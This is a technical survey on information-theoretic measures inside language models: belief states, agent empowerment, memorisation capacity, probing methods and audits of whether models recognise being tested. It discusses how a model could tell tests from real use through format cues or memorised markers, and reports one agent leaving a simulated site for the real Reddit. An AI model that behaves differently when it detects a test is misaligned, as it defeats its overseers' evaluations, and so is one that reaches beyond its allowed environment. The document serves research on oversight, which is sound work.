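Later experiments apply the same idea to language models. A hidden Markov model is a random process with a hidden state that changes at each step and influences the symbol it emits. An observer who knows the process can calculate the exact belief state with Bayes' rule. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) reports that such belief states appear in linear form in the activations of both recurrent networks and transformers, the type of network behind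 most language models. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports them in Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose language model, as it reads sequences from 40 hidden Markov models. For most of these processes, the language model's activations reflected more than how often one symbol follows another.

Symbol sequences are unlike ordinary text, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, hid a variable in prose. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight directions, chosen to be largely unrelated. After each token (a word or part of a word), the active direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Because Jerpelea knew these probabilities and could compute how each direction changed the model's choice of words,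 he or she could calculate the exact belief state at every token. A new 110-million-parameter model then learned to predict the documents without being given the directions.

A linear function of the new model's activations identified the active direction 57.7% of the time. The ideal observer managed 76.2%, and chance is 12.5%. Fano's inequality converts these figures into bits. If a guess about one of eight equally likely values is wrong with probability $e$, then the information is at least

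$$3 - H(e) - e\log_2 7,$$

where $H(e)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probability $e$. This gives at least 0.83 bits for the model and 1.54 for the ideal observer.

Each token provides only 0.05 to 0.1 nats (about 0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence about the direction. A direction stays active for 20 tokens on average, so the evidence can add up to roughly the 3 bits needed to identify it. A language model can therefore accumulate information about its situation from cues that are each very faint, as long as they persist, though this model had trained on 100 million tokens containing those cues.

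A second model was trained on text in which the active direction could switch to any of the other seven. It still reached 52% on the original documents, and it did as well as the first model until the first switch in each document. Most of the information therefore came from recognising the eight directions, and knowing the order of the ring added only a little.

### Influence on the environment

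Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use mutual information to measure an agent's influence. Empowerment is the information that an agent's actions carry about what happens later. The version they estimate is the average of

$$I(a_t; s_* \mid s_t),$$

where $a_t$ is the action, $s_t$ is the current state of the environment, and $s_*$ is the state a random number of steps later. It measures how much the action helps to predict the future for someone who already knows the current state.

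Their method, EELMA, works on transcripts of agents that read and write text.

1. A language model converts each observation and action into a short list of numbers.
2. One InfoNCE critic learns to match the current observation with a later observation from the same transcript.
3. A second critic does the same but also receives the action.
4. The estimate is the average difference between the two critics' scores on true pairs.

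Each critic's training objective is a lower bound on mutual information, but the difference between their scores is not a bound in either direction.

Song and colleagues checked the method in two text games whose true empowerment they could calculate, a small grid with obstacles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Across the states of each game, the rank correlation between estimates and true values was between 0.80 and 0.94. The typical error for a single state was 0.06 bits in the grid and 0.16 in the puzzle. These errors are large relative to the agents' average empowerment, which was only 0.19 and 0.29 bits in similar versions of the games.

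They then described the same states in varied wording. Simple counting treats each new description as a new state, so its errors rose to 0.30 and 0.44 bits. EELMA's errors were 0.05 and 0.13 bits.

Empowerment was also related to performance. Agents that were not told to reason before acting had much less empowerment, with 0.01 bits in the grid and 0.09 in the puzzle. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, more empowered agents earned more reward in three of four domains, with rank correlations from 0.83 to 0.94. The fourth domain, online shopping, showed no relationship, perhaps because its tasks depend on reasoning about prices. One model scored high on empowerment in a simulated copy of Reddit but did badly at the tasks, because in 40% of its attempts it left for external sites such as the real Reddit. In a customer-service test, weaker models scored higher on empowerment than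 stronger ones because they invented many different invalid commands and received a different error message for many of them.

The most promising result for safety comes from a website where the agent had to find login details on a hidden page. Typing valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, and typing invalid ones scored −0.09. The method could therefore help to find moments when an agent gains access to something, without a list of what to look for. But the true value cannot be negative, so the −0.09 shows that the estimates can be off by about 0.1 bits.

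A measurement of empowerment cannot replace a measurement of $I(S;R)$, because an agent can have either influence or knowledge without the other. If an agent presses buttons at random and each button turns on a different light, its actions carry full information about the lights even if it knows nothing about them. An agent that watches the lights but has no buttons can know exactly which ones are on but cannot affect them. Empowerment in this version is also zero for any agent that always takes the same action in a given state, because the action then adds nothing to what the state already reveals. The agents in these experiments probably had nonzero empowerment mainly because they were pursuing many different goals.

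### Counting the bits stored in weights

The information discussed so far changes from moment to moment. A network stores far more information in its weights, the parameters set during training.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure memorisation by compression. Any model that assigns probabilities to data can be used to compress that data, and an outcome with probability *q* takes about $-\log_2 q$ bits to encode. A model assigns a high probability to a text it has memorised, so the text's code is short.

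For ordinary text, a short code may also mean that the model has learned the language. To rule this out, Morris and colleagues trained models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. A token has 11 bits of entropy, so a sequence has 704, and there is no pattern to learn. If a data set *D* has *N* such sequences and the trained model assigns it the probability $q(D)$, the model has memorised

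$$704N + \log_2 q(D) \text{ bits}.$$

For example, if the code for a sequence shrinks from 704 bits to 100, the model has stored 604 bits about it.

Morris and colleagues trained models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters on data sets of increasing size. Each model memorised small data sets completely, but as the data sets grew, the total amount it memorised levelled off. They take this plateau as the model's capacity. The average capacity was 3.51 bits per parameter for models with 16-bit numbers and 3.83 for models with 32-bit numbers, so doubling the precision of the weights added only 9%. Their overall figure is about 3.6 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because a better training method might store more in the same weights.

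A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits in this way. Under McAllester and Stratos's theorem, certifying that much without assumptions about the distribution would take a number of samples with nearly four million digits. A single training run is enough here because Morris and colleagues generated the data themselves and so know its entropy exactly. They then need only an upper limit on the uncertainty that remains once the model is known, and the length of the code provides one. This is the same calculation as the Barber-Agakov bound for a yes-or-no *S*.

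Chance is also an implausible explanation for the saving. The probabilities a model assigns to all possible data sets add up to 1, so it can assign only a few of them much more than an equal share. If a model has never seen the data, the probability that it saves *k* bits or more is at most $2^{-k}$. For 100 bits, this is less than one in 10³⁰.

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so Morris and colleagues compare the model with a reference model trained on much more text. They count only the bits the model saves beyond those the reference model saves, which makes the result depend on how good the reference model is. Measured this way, memorisation of specific texts rises with the size of the data set until the model is nearly full, then falls as the model starts to learn general patterns instead.

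### Why the figures differ

Other measurements give between 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter.

| Study | What the network stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random sequences, trained from scratch | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Synthetic facts | About 2 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, all weights of a pretrained model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random sequences, adapters only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
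| Song and Ye | Random labels, very small networks | 0.785 |

Allen-Zhu and Li's 2024 estimate counts the facts that a model can recall about invented entities. A model also needs some of its capacity to process the questions and sentences containing these facts, which may explain part of the gap.

Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, applied the random-sequence method to adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. Adapters on the layers that process each position separately stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while adapters of about the same size on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03. Measurements after 16,000 training steps were 14% to 34% lower than after 256,000. As a control, Tan and colleagues computed the savings on sequences that the model had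 never seen and found less than 0.25 bits out of 704.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports the lowest figure, 0.785 bits per parameter. Its networks had only about 5,000 to 20,000 parameters and had to memorise a single random label for each input. Their training also included strong weight decay and dropout, which discourage memorisation, so the figure is weak evidence of how much they could have stored. Capacity in bits per parameter therefore depends on both the network and its training.

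With real facts, the entropy is uncertain again. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asks models 1,400 questions whose answers they cannot work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure institution was founded. If the year could be any of 500, the answer contains about 9 bits. Across 93 models of known size, the share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Li uses this relationship to estimate the size of models whose developers don't publish it, but the 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times the estimate. The estimate can also be too low for cautious models, which may refuse questions they could answer.

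Tan and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a single fact more exactly by planting the fact in its training data. They used random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits, as answers to questions about fictitious people. With supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on the correct answers, the adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared in one training example, 18.9 bits if it appeared in four, and 23.8 bits if it appeared in sixteen. With GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that rewards a model's own correct answers, the adapter stored nothing, because the model never guessed the numbers and so was never rewarded for them. A developer could use the same method to measure how much a model retains of a planted fact about the developer's testing procedures.

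### Stored facts and the present situation

The facts in a model's weights don't change between interactions, so by themselves they carry zero bits about *S*. The same is true of the $n\log_2 m$ bits that Harwood and colleagues find in an optimal policy. Stored facts matter when they help a model interpret its input. Suppose a developer puts the same secret eight-digit number into every test prompt and a new random number into every real one. A model that has stored the secret number can tell tests from real use almost without error. To a model that hasn't, the number in any single prompt looks random. The first model needs 26.4 bits in its weights to gain about 1 bit about its situation in each interaction. A model that has memorised a published benchmark's questions is in a similar position when one of them appears in a prompt.

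Even a model that stores the number might not recognise it elsewhere if it learned it as the answer to one particular question. Mutual information doesn't reflect any of these differences, since $I(S;R)$ is about 1 bit in both models if their activations preserve the prompt.

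## Probes and the information they can use

In the example of the secret number, both models' activations hold about 1 bit about *S*, but only one of the models can use it. An object can even hold information without knowing anything. Suppose a computer with a camera searches a shipping container for an item and stores the item's position in its memory. The light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case, where it causes tiny physical changes that depend on where the item is. The case may therefore hold as much information about the position as the memory does, yet nobody would say that the case knows where the item is. Although heat and stray light blur this imprint and reduce the information it holds, the main difference from the memory is that nothing reads the imprint or acts on it.

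The same problem arose in research on language with probes, the simple classifiers that researchers train to predict some property from a model's activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proposed treating a probe as an estimator of the mutual information between the activations and the property. They showed that, by the data processing inequality, a model's activations hold no more information about any property than the text does, and exactly as much if different texts always produce different activations. A perfect probe for grammar would therefore measure a fact about the language, not the model. Likewise, a perfect probe for *S* would measure how clearly the prompts reveal whether they are tests.

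Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different prompts always produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the usual design of language models. The proof resembles the one about optimal policies. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their activations at the last token is an analytic function of the weights, and some weights separate the two prompts, so the set of weights that make the distance zero has zero volume. Randomly chosen initial weights therefore separate all prompts with probability 1, and gradient descent preserves this over any finite number of steps. The proof treats activations as exact numbers. Coarse rounding could give two prompts the same activations, but no such pair appeared in billions of comparisons across six models.

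Real probes, unlike perfect ones, can miss information that is present. Pimentel and colleagues trained networks to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, once from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and once from fixed word vectors that ignore context. BERT's activations determine the word, so they must hold at least as much information about its part of speech as the word's vector does. Yet the estimated information was higher for BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech remained with BERT and 0.23 with the word vectors. The probes had too little training data to extract all the information, so the results depended on how easy it was to extract.

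### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this ease of extraction into a definition. The auditor first chooses a class of predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in the class can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(S|R) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[R](S)\right].$$

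Here $f[R](S)$ is the probability that the predictor *f* gives to the true value of *S* after receiving *R*. The usable information is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R\to S) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(S) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(S|R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal{V}}(S)$ is the lowest loss without any input. The class must include predictors that ignore their input, which keeps the result from being negative. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. For a smaller class that can at least output the base rate of tests, it is a lower bound on $I(S;R)$.

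Processing can increase usable information but not mutual information. Decrypting a message is one example. For another, suppose a layer encodes *S* in two numbers whose signs match in tests and differ in real use. A linear probe can extract 0 bits from this layer. If the next layer multiplies the two numbers, the product is positive in tests and negative in real use, so a linear probe can extract the full bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both layers. Usable information therefore depends on how the model has processed its input, which makes it much closer than mutual information to what people mean by recognising a test.

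Usable information also comes with a guarantee. Let $\hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}$ be the value computed from *N* samples, using the best predictors for those samples. If the natural logarithm of every predicted probability lies between −*B* and *B*, then with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$\left|I_{\mathcal{V}} - \hat{I}_{\mathcal{V}}\right| \le 4\,\mathfrak{R}_N + 2B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{N}} \text{ nats}.$$

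$\mathfrak{R}_N$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how well its predictors can fit random noise on *N* samples. The formula does not include the true mutual information. For linear probes whose weights and activations are small enough to keep every probability between 1% and 99%, the margin is roughly $63/\sqrt{N}$ bits at 95% confidence. This is 0.63 bits with 10,000 labelled interactions and 0.06 bits with a million, regardless of how many neurons the layer has.

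The guarantee works in both directions, so an auditor can certify an upper limit on how much information linear probes of this kind extract. Reducing the margin to 0.005 bits would take about 160 million interactions. For the class of all functions, the complexity term never shrinks, so the guarantee is empty and no number of samples can certify that a system is ignorant.

A ceiling on the information one class of predictors can use does not carry over to another class. Xu and colleagues trained networks to produce features that hide a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from one class of predictors. On three standard datasets, the features hid the attribute well from that class, but predictors from other classes could usually recover more of it. A model's own later layers could be one of these other classes.

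### Separating the model from the probe

A flexible probe can score well by memorising answers during its own training. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this memorisation by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They call the difference in accuracy between the real task and the random one "selectivity". With activations from the language model ELMo, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and reproduced the random labels with 71.2%, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network was barely more accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but reached 92.8% on the random labels.

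Pimentel and colleagues object that there is no reason to stop a probe from memorising, and that the most accurate probe gives the tightest bound on mutual information. They are right about the bound if the probe is tested on new data from the distribution of interest. Memorising words helped Hewitt and Liang's probes because the same words appeared in training and testing. Prompts in an audit also share sources and templates between training and testing. An auditor can give each source a random label and check whether the probe reproduces these labels on new prompts from the same sources. If it does, the probe can recognise sources, and the auditor should test it on sources absent from its training data.

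The result of a control task also depends on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), probes of the same kind were substantially less accurate on random labels when the activations came from an untrained model. An auditor therefore cannot attribute a low control score to the probe alone, because the activations may make words hard to identify.

Other controls target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict the success of hidden states taken from different points in a model's written reasoning. Such a probe could score well just by detecting how far into the reasoning a state came from and predicting the usual success rate there. For the control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states from the same position, which leaves each position's success rate unchanged. All 50 probes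 at the main layers did better than their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for another. An audit can control for a prompt's subject or format in the same way, by shuffling *S* only among prompts that share it.

Accuracy also doesn't show how much training a probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this in bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels and must send them to Bob. She sends the first block of labels without compression. Both then train the same probe on that block, so Alice can use its predictions to compress the next block and Bob can use them to decode it. They repeat this with more and more data. If the labels are easy to read from the activations, the probe soon predicts well and the total message is short.

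Suppose an auditor has 800 labelled interactions, half of them tests. The first 100 labels take 1 bit each to encode, the next 100 take 0.8 bits each, the next 200 take 0.7 and the last 400 take 0.6. The total is 560 bits instead of 800, which saves 0.3 bits per interaction. The final probe alone would suggest a saving of 0.4 bits, and the difference arises because the earlier labels were encoded while the probe was still learning. Voita and Titov note that the average saving cannot exceed the mutual information. The auditor also needs no separate data to evaluate the probe, because it always predicts labels it has not yet seen. As with memorised sequences, the probability of saving at least 20 bits by chance is less than one in a million.

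Counting the bits needed to send the labels can reverse a misleading comparison based on accuracy. In the lowest layer of ELMo, a neural probe was more accurate on random labels than on real parts of speech (96.3% against 93.7%). But the random labels took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones took 173,000, so the real ones were much easier to learn.

A third problem is that a probe may extract only what a much simpler source already provides. Researchers often subtract the score of a baseline, such as the word alone, but this understates what the activations add if they lack information that the baseline contains. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives one probe the baseline and the activations together, and another probe the baseline with zeros in place of the activations. The difference between the two probes' scores estimates the usable information that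 the activations add. Suppose the baseline is the prompt's format, which gives 0.6 bits about *S*, while the activations give 0.5 and the two together give 0.9. Simple subtraction gives −0.1 bits, while the conditional method gives 0.3.

In the second contextual layer of ELMo, this change raised the estimate for parts of speech from 0.16 to 0.20 bits. In an audit, however, activations can score above zero because they make the format easier for a linear probe to use, even if they add no information beyond it. A more flexible predictor for the baseline reduces this risk.

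### A one-bit audit from start to finish

An auditor wants to know whether a model's activations show that it is being tested, and proceeds as follows.

1. Collect 500 test prompts and 500 real ones, matched as closely as possible in subject and format, and record the activations for each.
2. Set aside 600 prompts to train the probe, 200 to choose its settings and 200 for the final test, with equal shares of tests and real prompts in each part. Keep all prompts from one source in the same part.
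3. Train a linear probe on each layer, and choose the layer and settings that do best on the second part.
4. Run the chosen probe once on the final 200 prompts. It classifies 170 of them correctly, which is 85%.

Fano's inequality turns this accuracy into bits. With only two possible values, the term for the number of wrong answers disappears, and for equal shares of tests and real use

$$I(S;R) \ge 1 - H(e),$$

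where $e$ is again the error rate. For $e = 0.15$ the entropy $H(e)$ is 0.61 bits, so the estimated lower bound is 0.39 bits.

The true accuracy may be lower than 85%, since 200 prompts are a small sample. The exact 95% interval runs from about 79.3% to 89.6%, and its lower end gives 0.26 bits. To report this figure, the auditor only has to assume that the prompts are independent. With 2,000 final prompts and the same accuracy, the lower end would give 0.35 bits. Prompts from the same benchmark resemble each other, so 200 prompts from ten benchmarks may be equivalent to far fewer independent ones. As with binned activations, only the lower end of the interval applies to *R*.

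| Accuracy | Lower bound from Fano's inequality (bits) |
|---|---|
| 55% | 0.007 |
| 60% | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.119 |
| 85% | 0.390 |
| 95% | 0.714 |
| 99% | 0.919 |

Even 99% accuracy guarantees only 0.92 bits, according to *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020). That thesis also shows that, for a given accuracy, the information is lowest when the two kinds of error are equally common. If all 30 mistakes in the audit came from mistaking tests for real use, the probe's guesses would carry 0.49 bits instead of 0.39. The auditor can calculate this from the four counts of right and wrong answers. *Estimating mutual information in high dimensions via classification error* (2016) reports that researchers who decode brain scans commonly use these counts to calculate a lower bound on the information, and warns that the bound from Fano's inequality may be a vast underestimate.

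Accuracy also discards the probe's confidence. Suppose the probe assigns 98% probability to its answer on 100 of the 200 prompts and gets 98 right, and assigns 72% on the other 100 and gets 72 right. It is again correct on 170 prompts. Its average logarithmic loss (also called cross-entropy) is 0.50 bits, so the estimated lower bound is $1 - 0.50 = 0.50$ bits, about a quarter higher than the estimate from accuracy alone.

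The usual approximate 95% interval for this figure is ±0.11 bits, which puts the lower end at 0.39, but that interval depends heavily on the two confident mistakes. The distribution-free margin from McAllester and Stratos's formula is 0.54 bits, which is larger than the estimate itself, so it can't certify that the probe has any information. With only 200 prompts, the loss gives the better estimate, but an auditor who needs a guarantee does better with the accuracy.

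The loss requires calibrated probabilities. If the probe always gave 99% to its answer but was right only 85% of the time, the result would be −0.01 bits. The auditor can correct this overconfidence using the same prompts used to choose the settings.

The two methods differ most when the information comes from rare cases. For the system that does harm in 1% of its real interactions and never in tests, someone who sees only its actions can guess correctly whether an interaction is real at most 50.5% of the time. From that accuracy, Fano's inequality gives 0.00007 bits, while the logarithmic loss of a well-calibrated predictor gives the full 0.005 bits.

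### Format and other surface cues

A probe can also succeed by detecting something that merely accompanies tests in the auditor's data. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a linear probe in the usual way, on length-matched benchmark questions and opening messages from real chatbot conversations. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite real requests in benchmark format, such as multiple-choice questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as tests in conversational form. The table shows how often the probe, at one layer of the model, classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation. The probe in the second row was trained on all four kinds.

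| Training | Benchmark questions | Conversational tests | Real requests | Real requests in benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual two kinds | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe would get about 0.95 bits on the two kinds of prompt it was trained on, and almost zero on an equal mixture of all four kinds. Rewriting the requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to layout.

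Devbunova interprets the second row as evidence that a probe can learn the real distinction once format no longer reveals it. That seems too generous, because the new prompts in that test came only from the four sources the second probe had trained on. It may have learned to recognise each source, including traces left by the rewriting model. Neither probe classified any prompt from AdvBench or HarmBench, two well-known safety benchmarks, as an evaluation.

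Such cues can be strong enough to detect without a model's activations. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined 400 prompts that several studies have used to score probes for evaluation awareness. A classifier that used only how often each word appeared separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.993, while prompt length alone gave 0.595. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" pointed to a real user.

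Noël also adapted control tasks to probes that use the average difference between paired prompts. Randomly reversing some of the pairs makes the resulting direction meaningless. The published score was the AUROC's largest distance from 0.5 at any layer, and for four models the meaningless directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. Picking the best of many layers and counting a deviation in either direction as success produces a respectable score from noise. An auditor avoids this by choosing the layer and the direction on other data, as in step 3.

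Heidari and colleagues matched the prompts in each of their 16 pairs for style, length and topic, which makes their direction less likely to encode one of these. But even a direction that encodes none of them can produce scores that reflect format when the prompts being scored differ in format.

Auditors can measure the problem beforehand with usable information. In *Data Checklist*, Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) train a predictor on one feature of the input and compare it with a predictor trained on the whole input. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, the full text gave 0.969 bits. The words that the two sentences share gave 0.289 bits by themselves, although they should reveal little. In a dataset of offensive tweets, a list of offensive words gave 0.563 of the 0.649 bits that the full text gave. For an audit,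 the feature would be the layout, length or vocabulary of the prompt. If it gives nearly as many bits about *S* as the activations do, the auditor needs better prompts before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Surface cues are still information. If users rarely send multiple-choice questions, the format is good evidence of a test, and a model could use it as the probe does. But the bits the probe recovers do not show that the model connects the format with being tested.

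### Information that the probe misses or the model ignores

A probe that does no better than chance does not show that an AI system lacks the information, because a different probe might succeed. The evidence is stronger if more flexible probes also fail, though these need more data. The later layers of a language model can compute far more than a linear probe can, so a linear probe's failure is weak evidence about what the model itself could extract.

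Conversely, a probe can extract information that the model never uses. Geiger notes that a layer can hold everything needed for a correct answer while the rest of the network cannot access it. Similarly, a language model might record a prompt's format along a direction that no later layer depends on. A linear probe would easily extract that bit, but the model would behave the same without it, just as the computer would behave the same without the object's imprint on its case.

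To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A common method is to delete the direction that the probe found. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that deleting a single direction does not test whether the model needs the information, because the same information may also lie along other directions. The auditor should therefore train a new probe on the altered activations. If the new probe still predicts *S*, the deletion did not remove the information, and unchanged behaviour is no evidence that the model ignores it.

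## Measurements inside language models

A probe and a model's own words can give conflicting evidence about whether the model recognises a test. Heidari and colleagues measured this disagreement in six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, from the Qwen3, Olmo3, Gemma4 and Nemotron3 families. They derived a direction from 16 prompt pairs, and scores along it separated 100 MASK questions from 100 WildChat conversations in every model, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.7 corresponds to about 0.09 bits of information about *S*.

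Each model then answered 1,000 MASK questions three times, and GPT-5.4 graded how clearly each output showed awareness of being tested. A grade of 0 meant no sign, 1 a weak or ambiguous sign, 2 explicit recognition, and 3 a change in the answer because of it. At least 93.9% of each model's outputs got a 0. Heidari and colleagues used KSG to estimate the mutual information between the probe score and the grade. The estimate was below 0.04 nats (0.06 bits) at every layer of every model, and each model's highest estimate was within about 0.006 nats of the highest estimate for random directions. They conclude that the probe and the grade track different signals. Yet when they pushed activations along the probe's direction, several models talked more about being tested.

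The estimate concerns only whether a model's output mentions testing more often on the test prompts that the probe ranks as most test-like. It is not an estimate of $I(S;R)$. All the prompts came from a benchmark, so *S* was always "test" and had no entropy.

### A ceiling set by rare statements

A grade that is nearly always 0 has very little entropy, and the mutual information cannot exceed that entropy. The table gives the resulting upper limits, calculated from the published shares of each grade.

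| Model | Outputs graded above 0, out of 3,000 | Entropy of the grade (nats) | Highest possible rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 183 | 0.236 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 163 | 0.219 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 158 | 0.211 | 0.39 |
| Olmo3-7B | 97 | 0.150 | 0.31 |
| Gemma4-31B | 39 | 0.073 | 0.20 |
| Nemotron3-49B | 5 | 0.014 | 0.07 |

Heidari and colleagues argue that a real connection would produce clearly nonzero values even though most grades are 0, but this depends on the model. For Olmo3-32B, 0.04 nats is about a sixth of the highest possible value, so an accurate estimate below 0.04 would rule out a close relationship. The true value for Nemotron3-49B would be below 0.04 nats even if the probe predicted every grade perfectly.

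KSG would probably miss such a perfect relationship in Nemotron. Three of its outputs got a 1 and two got a 3. Heidari and colleagues used a standard software library's default setting, which uses each sample's three nearest neighbours. None of the five outputs has three others with the same grade, so each one's neighbourhood has to include outputs with a different grade. This makes the neighbourhood so wide that it covers nearly the whole range of probe scores, and the five outputs add almost nothing to the estimate. With perfect prediction, the true value would be 0.014 nats and KSG would return about 0.002. At the observed rate, it would take about 60,000 outputs to get 100 with a grade above 0.

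The rank correlation has a ceiling for the same reason. If a share *p* of the outputs have a grade above 0 and nearly all of those have the same grade, it cannot exceed about

$$\sqrt{3p(1-p)}.$$

The ratio of the observed correlation to this ceiling is about $2\,\text{AUROC}-1$, where the AUROC measures how well the probe score picks out the outputs with a grade above 0. The highest correlation in the study, 0.188 for Qwen3-32B, is nearly half of the ceiling and corresponds to an AUROC of 0.74, which would have counted as a success in the first experiment. However, it is the best result from more than 60 layers, and the best random direction reached 0.134, or an AUROC of 0.67. The published figure is also an absolute value, so it doesn't show whether the model's outputs discussed testing more for the prompts that the probe ranked as test-like or for the others.

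Changes in the ceiling also complicate comparisons between stages of training. Using the public intermediate versions of Olmo3, Heidari and colleagues found that the base model already separates tests from real conversations before any fine-tuning. In the base model, the probe score shared no more information with the grade than random directions did. In later stages, it shared 0.005 to 0.015 nats more, which they interpret as a small increase in agreement. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the entropy of the grade, which sets the ceiling, also rose from 0.037 to 0.166 nats after the first stage of fine-tuning, because the model made more statements that the judge could flag. The information may therefore have increased because the model mentions tests more often, even if the probe predicts those mentions no better than before.

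A second judge with a scale from 0 to 100 removed the ceiling but changed what the grade measured. It graded more than half of the fine-tuned Olmo3 models' outputs above 0, most of them near 98. Heidari and colleagues read 80 outputs that the first judge had graded 0 and the second at least 75. Only four explicitly mentioned evaluation, and most just reasoned about a role or an instruction in the prompt. The highest estimate with the second judge was 0.15 nats, and the probe still had no meaningful advantage over a random direction. These results hardly bear on evaluation awareness, because that judge mostly graded something else.

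### What a random direction measures

Comparing a probe with a random direction is sensible because an estimator's bias affects both in much the same way. But in principle, the true mutual information with the grade is also the same for both, rather than zero for the random direction. Different prompts almost always have different positions even along a random direction, so a prompt's position contains everything the prompt reveals about the grade.

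The two can differ in how smoothly the grade varies along the direction, since KSG detects only patterns that extend over several neighbouring samples. Even so, the design can raise the KSG estimates for random directions. When the researchers read the probe at the end of the prompt, the three outputs for that prompt share one probe score. If some prompts provoke remarks about testing and others don't, the outputs for one prompt will tend to have similar grades, and KSG can pick up some of this similarity along any direction.

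The baseline is also hard to beat. Heidari and colleagues drew ten random directions per layer and used the highest result as the baseline. A probe no better than another random direction would beat all ten only about one time in eleven. For the rank correlation, the probe beat them in two of the six models, which would happen by chance roughly 10% of the time. The comparison therefore rules out a large advantage for the probe, but not a modest one.

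Their control for the first experiment is weaker. They report that random directions separate MASK from WildChat with an average AUROC near 0.5. But a random direction is as likely as its reverse, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.7 into 0.3, so the average would be about 0.5 whatever the activations contain. The relevant comparison is Noël's, which measures how far the AUROC of a single meaningless direction is from 0.5 at its best layer.

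### The best layer in many models

Picking the best layer is standard practice. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) probed 35 open models from seven families. They computed directions from contrasting prompts and tested them on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), some labelled as tests and others as real use. The highest AUROC was 0.86, in a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. The median best layer was 46% of the way through the network, which they take as evidence that models encode the difference between tests and real use early on.

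Averaged over all of a model's layers, however, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.66, and close to 0.5 for most models. A few layers might hold a strong signal, or the AUROC might vary widely from layer to layer for reasons unrelated to testing, with the maximum being high only by chance. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists the values for every layer of three small models, and for Gemma 3-4B four consecutive layers have AUROCs of 0.44, 0.75, 0.44 and 0.72. Each layer of a transformer adds to the activations it receives and passes on the sum, so a real signal should change more gradually.

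Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same kind of probe and the same SAD task on 11 models. In two families, the layer where the probe worked best moved from late to early as models grew. In Qwen 2.5, it was at 96% and 97% of the depth for the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, 56% for 7 billion, and 2% and 3% for 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion, was an exception at 33%. The AUROC did not rise steadily with size. It stayed between 0.69 and 0.79 in Qwen 2.5 and fell from 0.76 to 0.59 in Gemma 2. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the SAD questions and found no sign of it.

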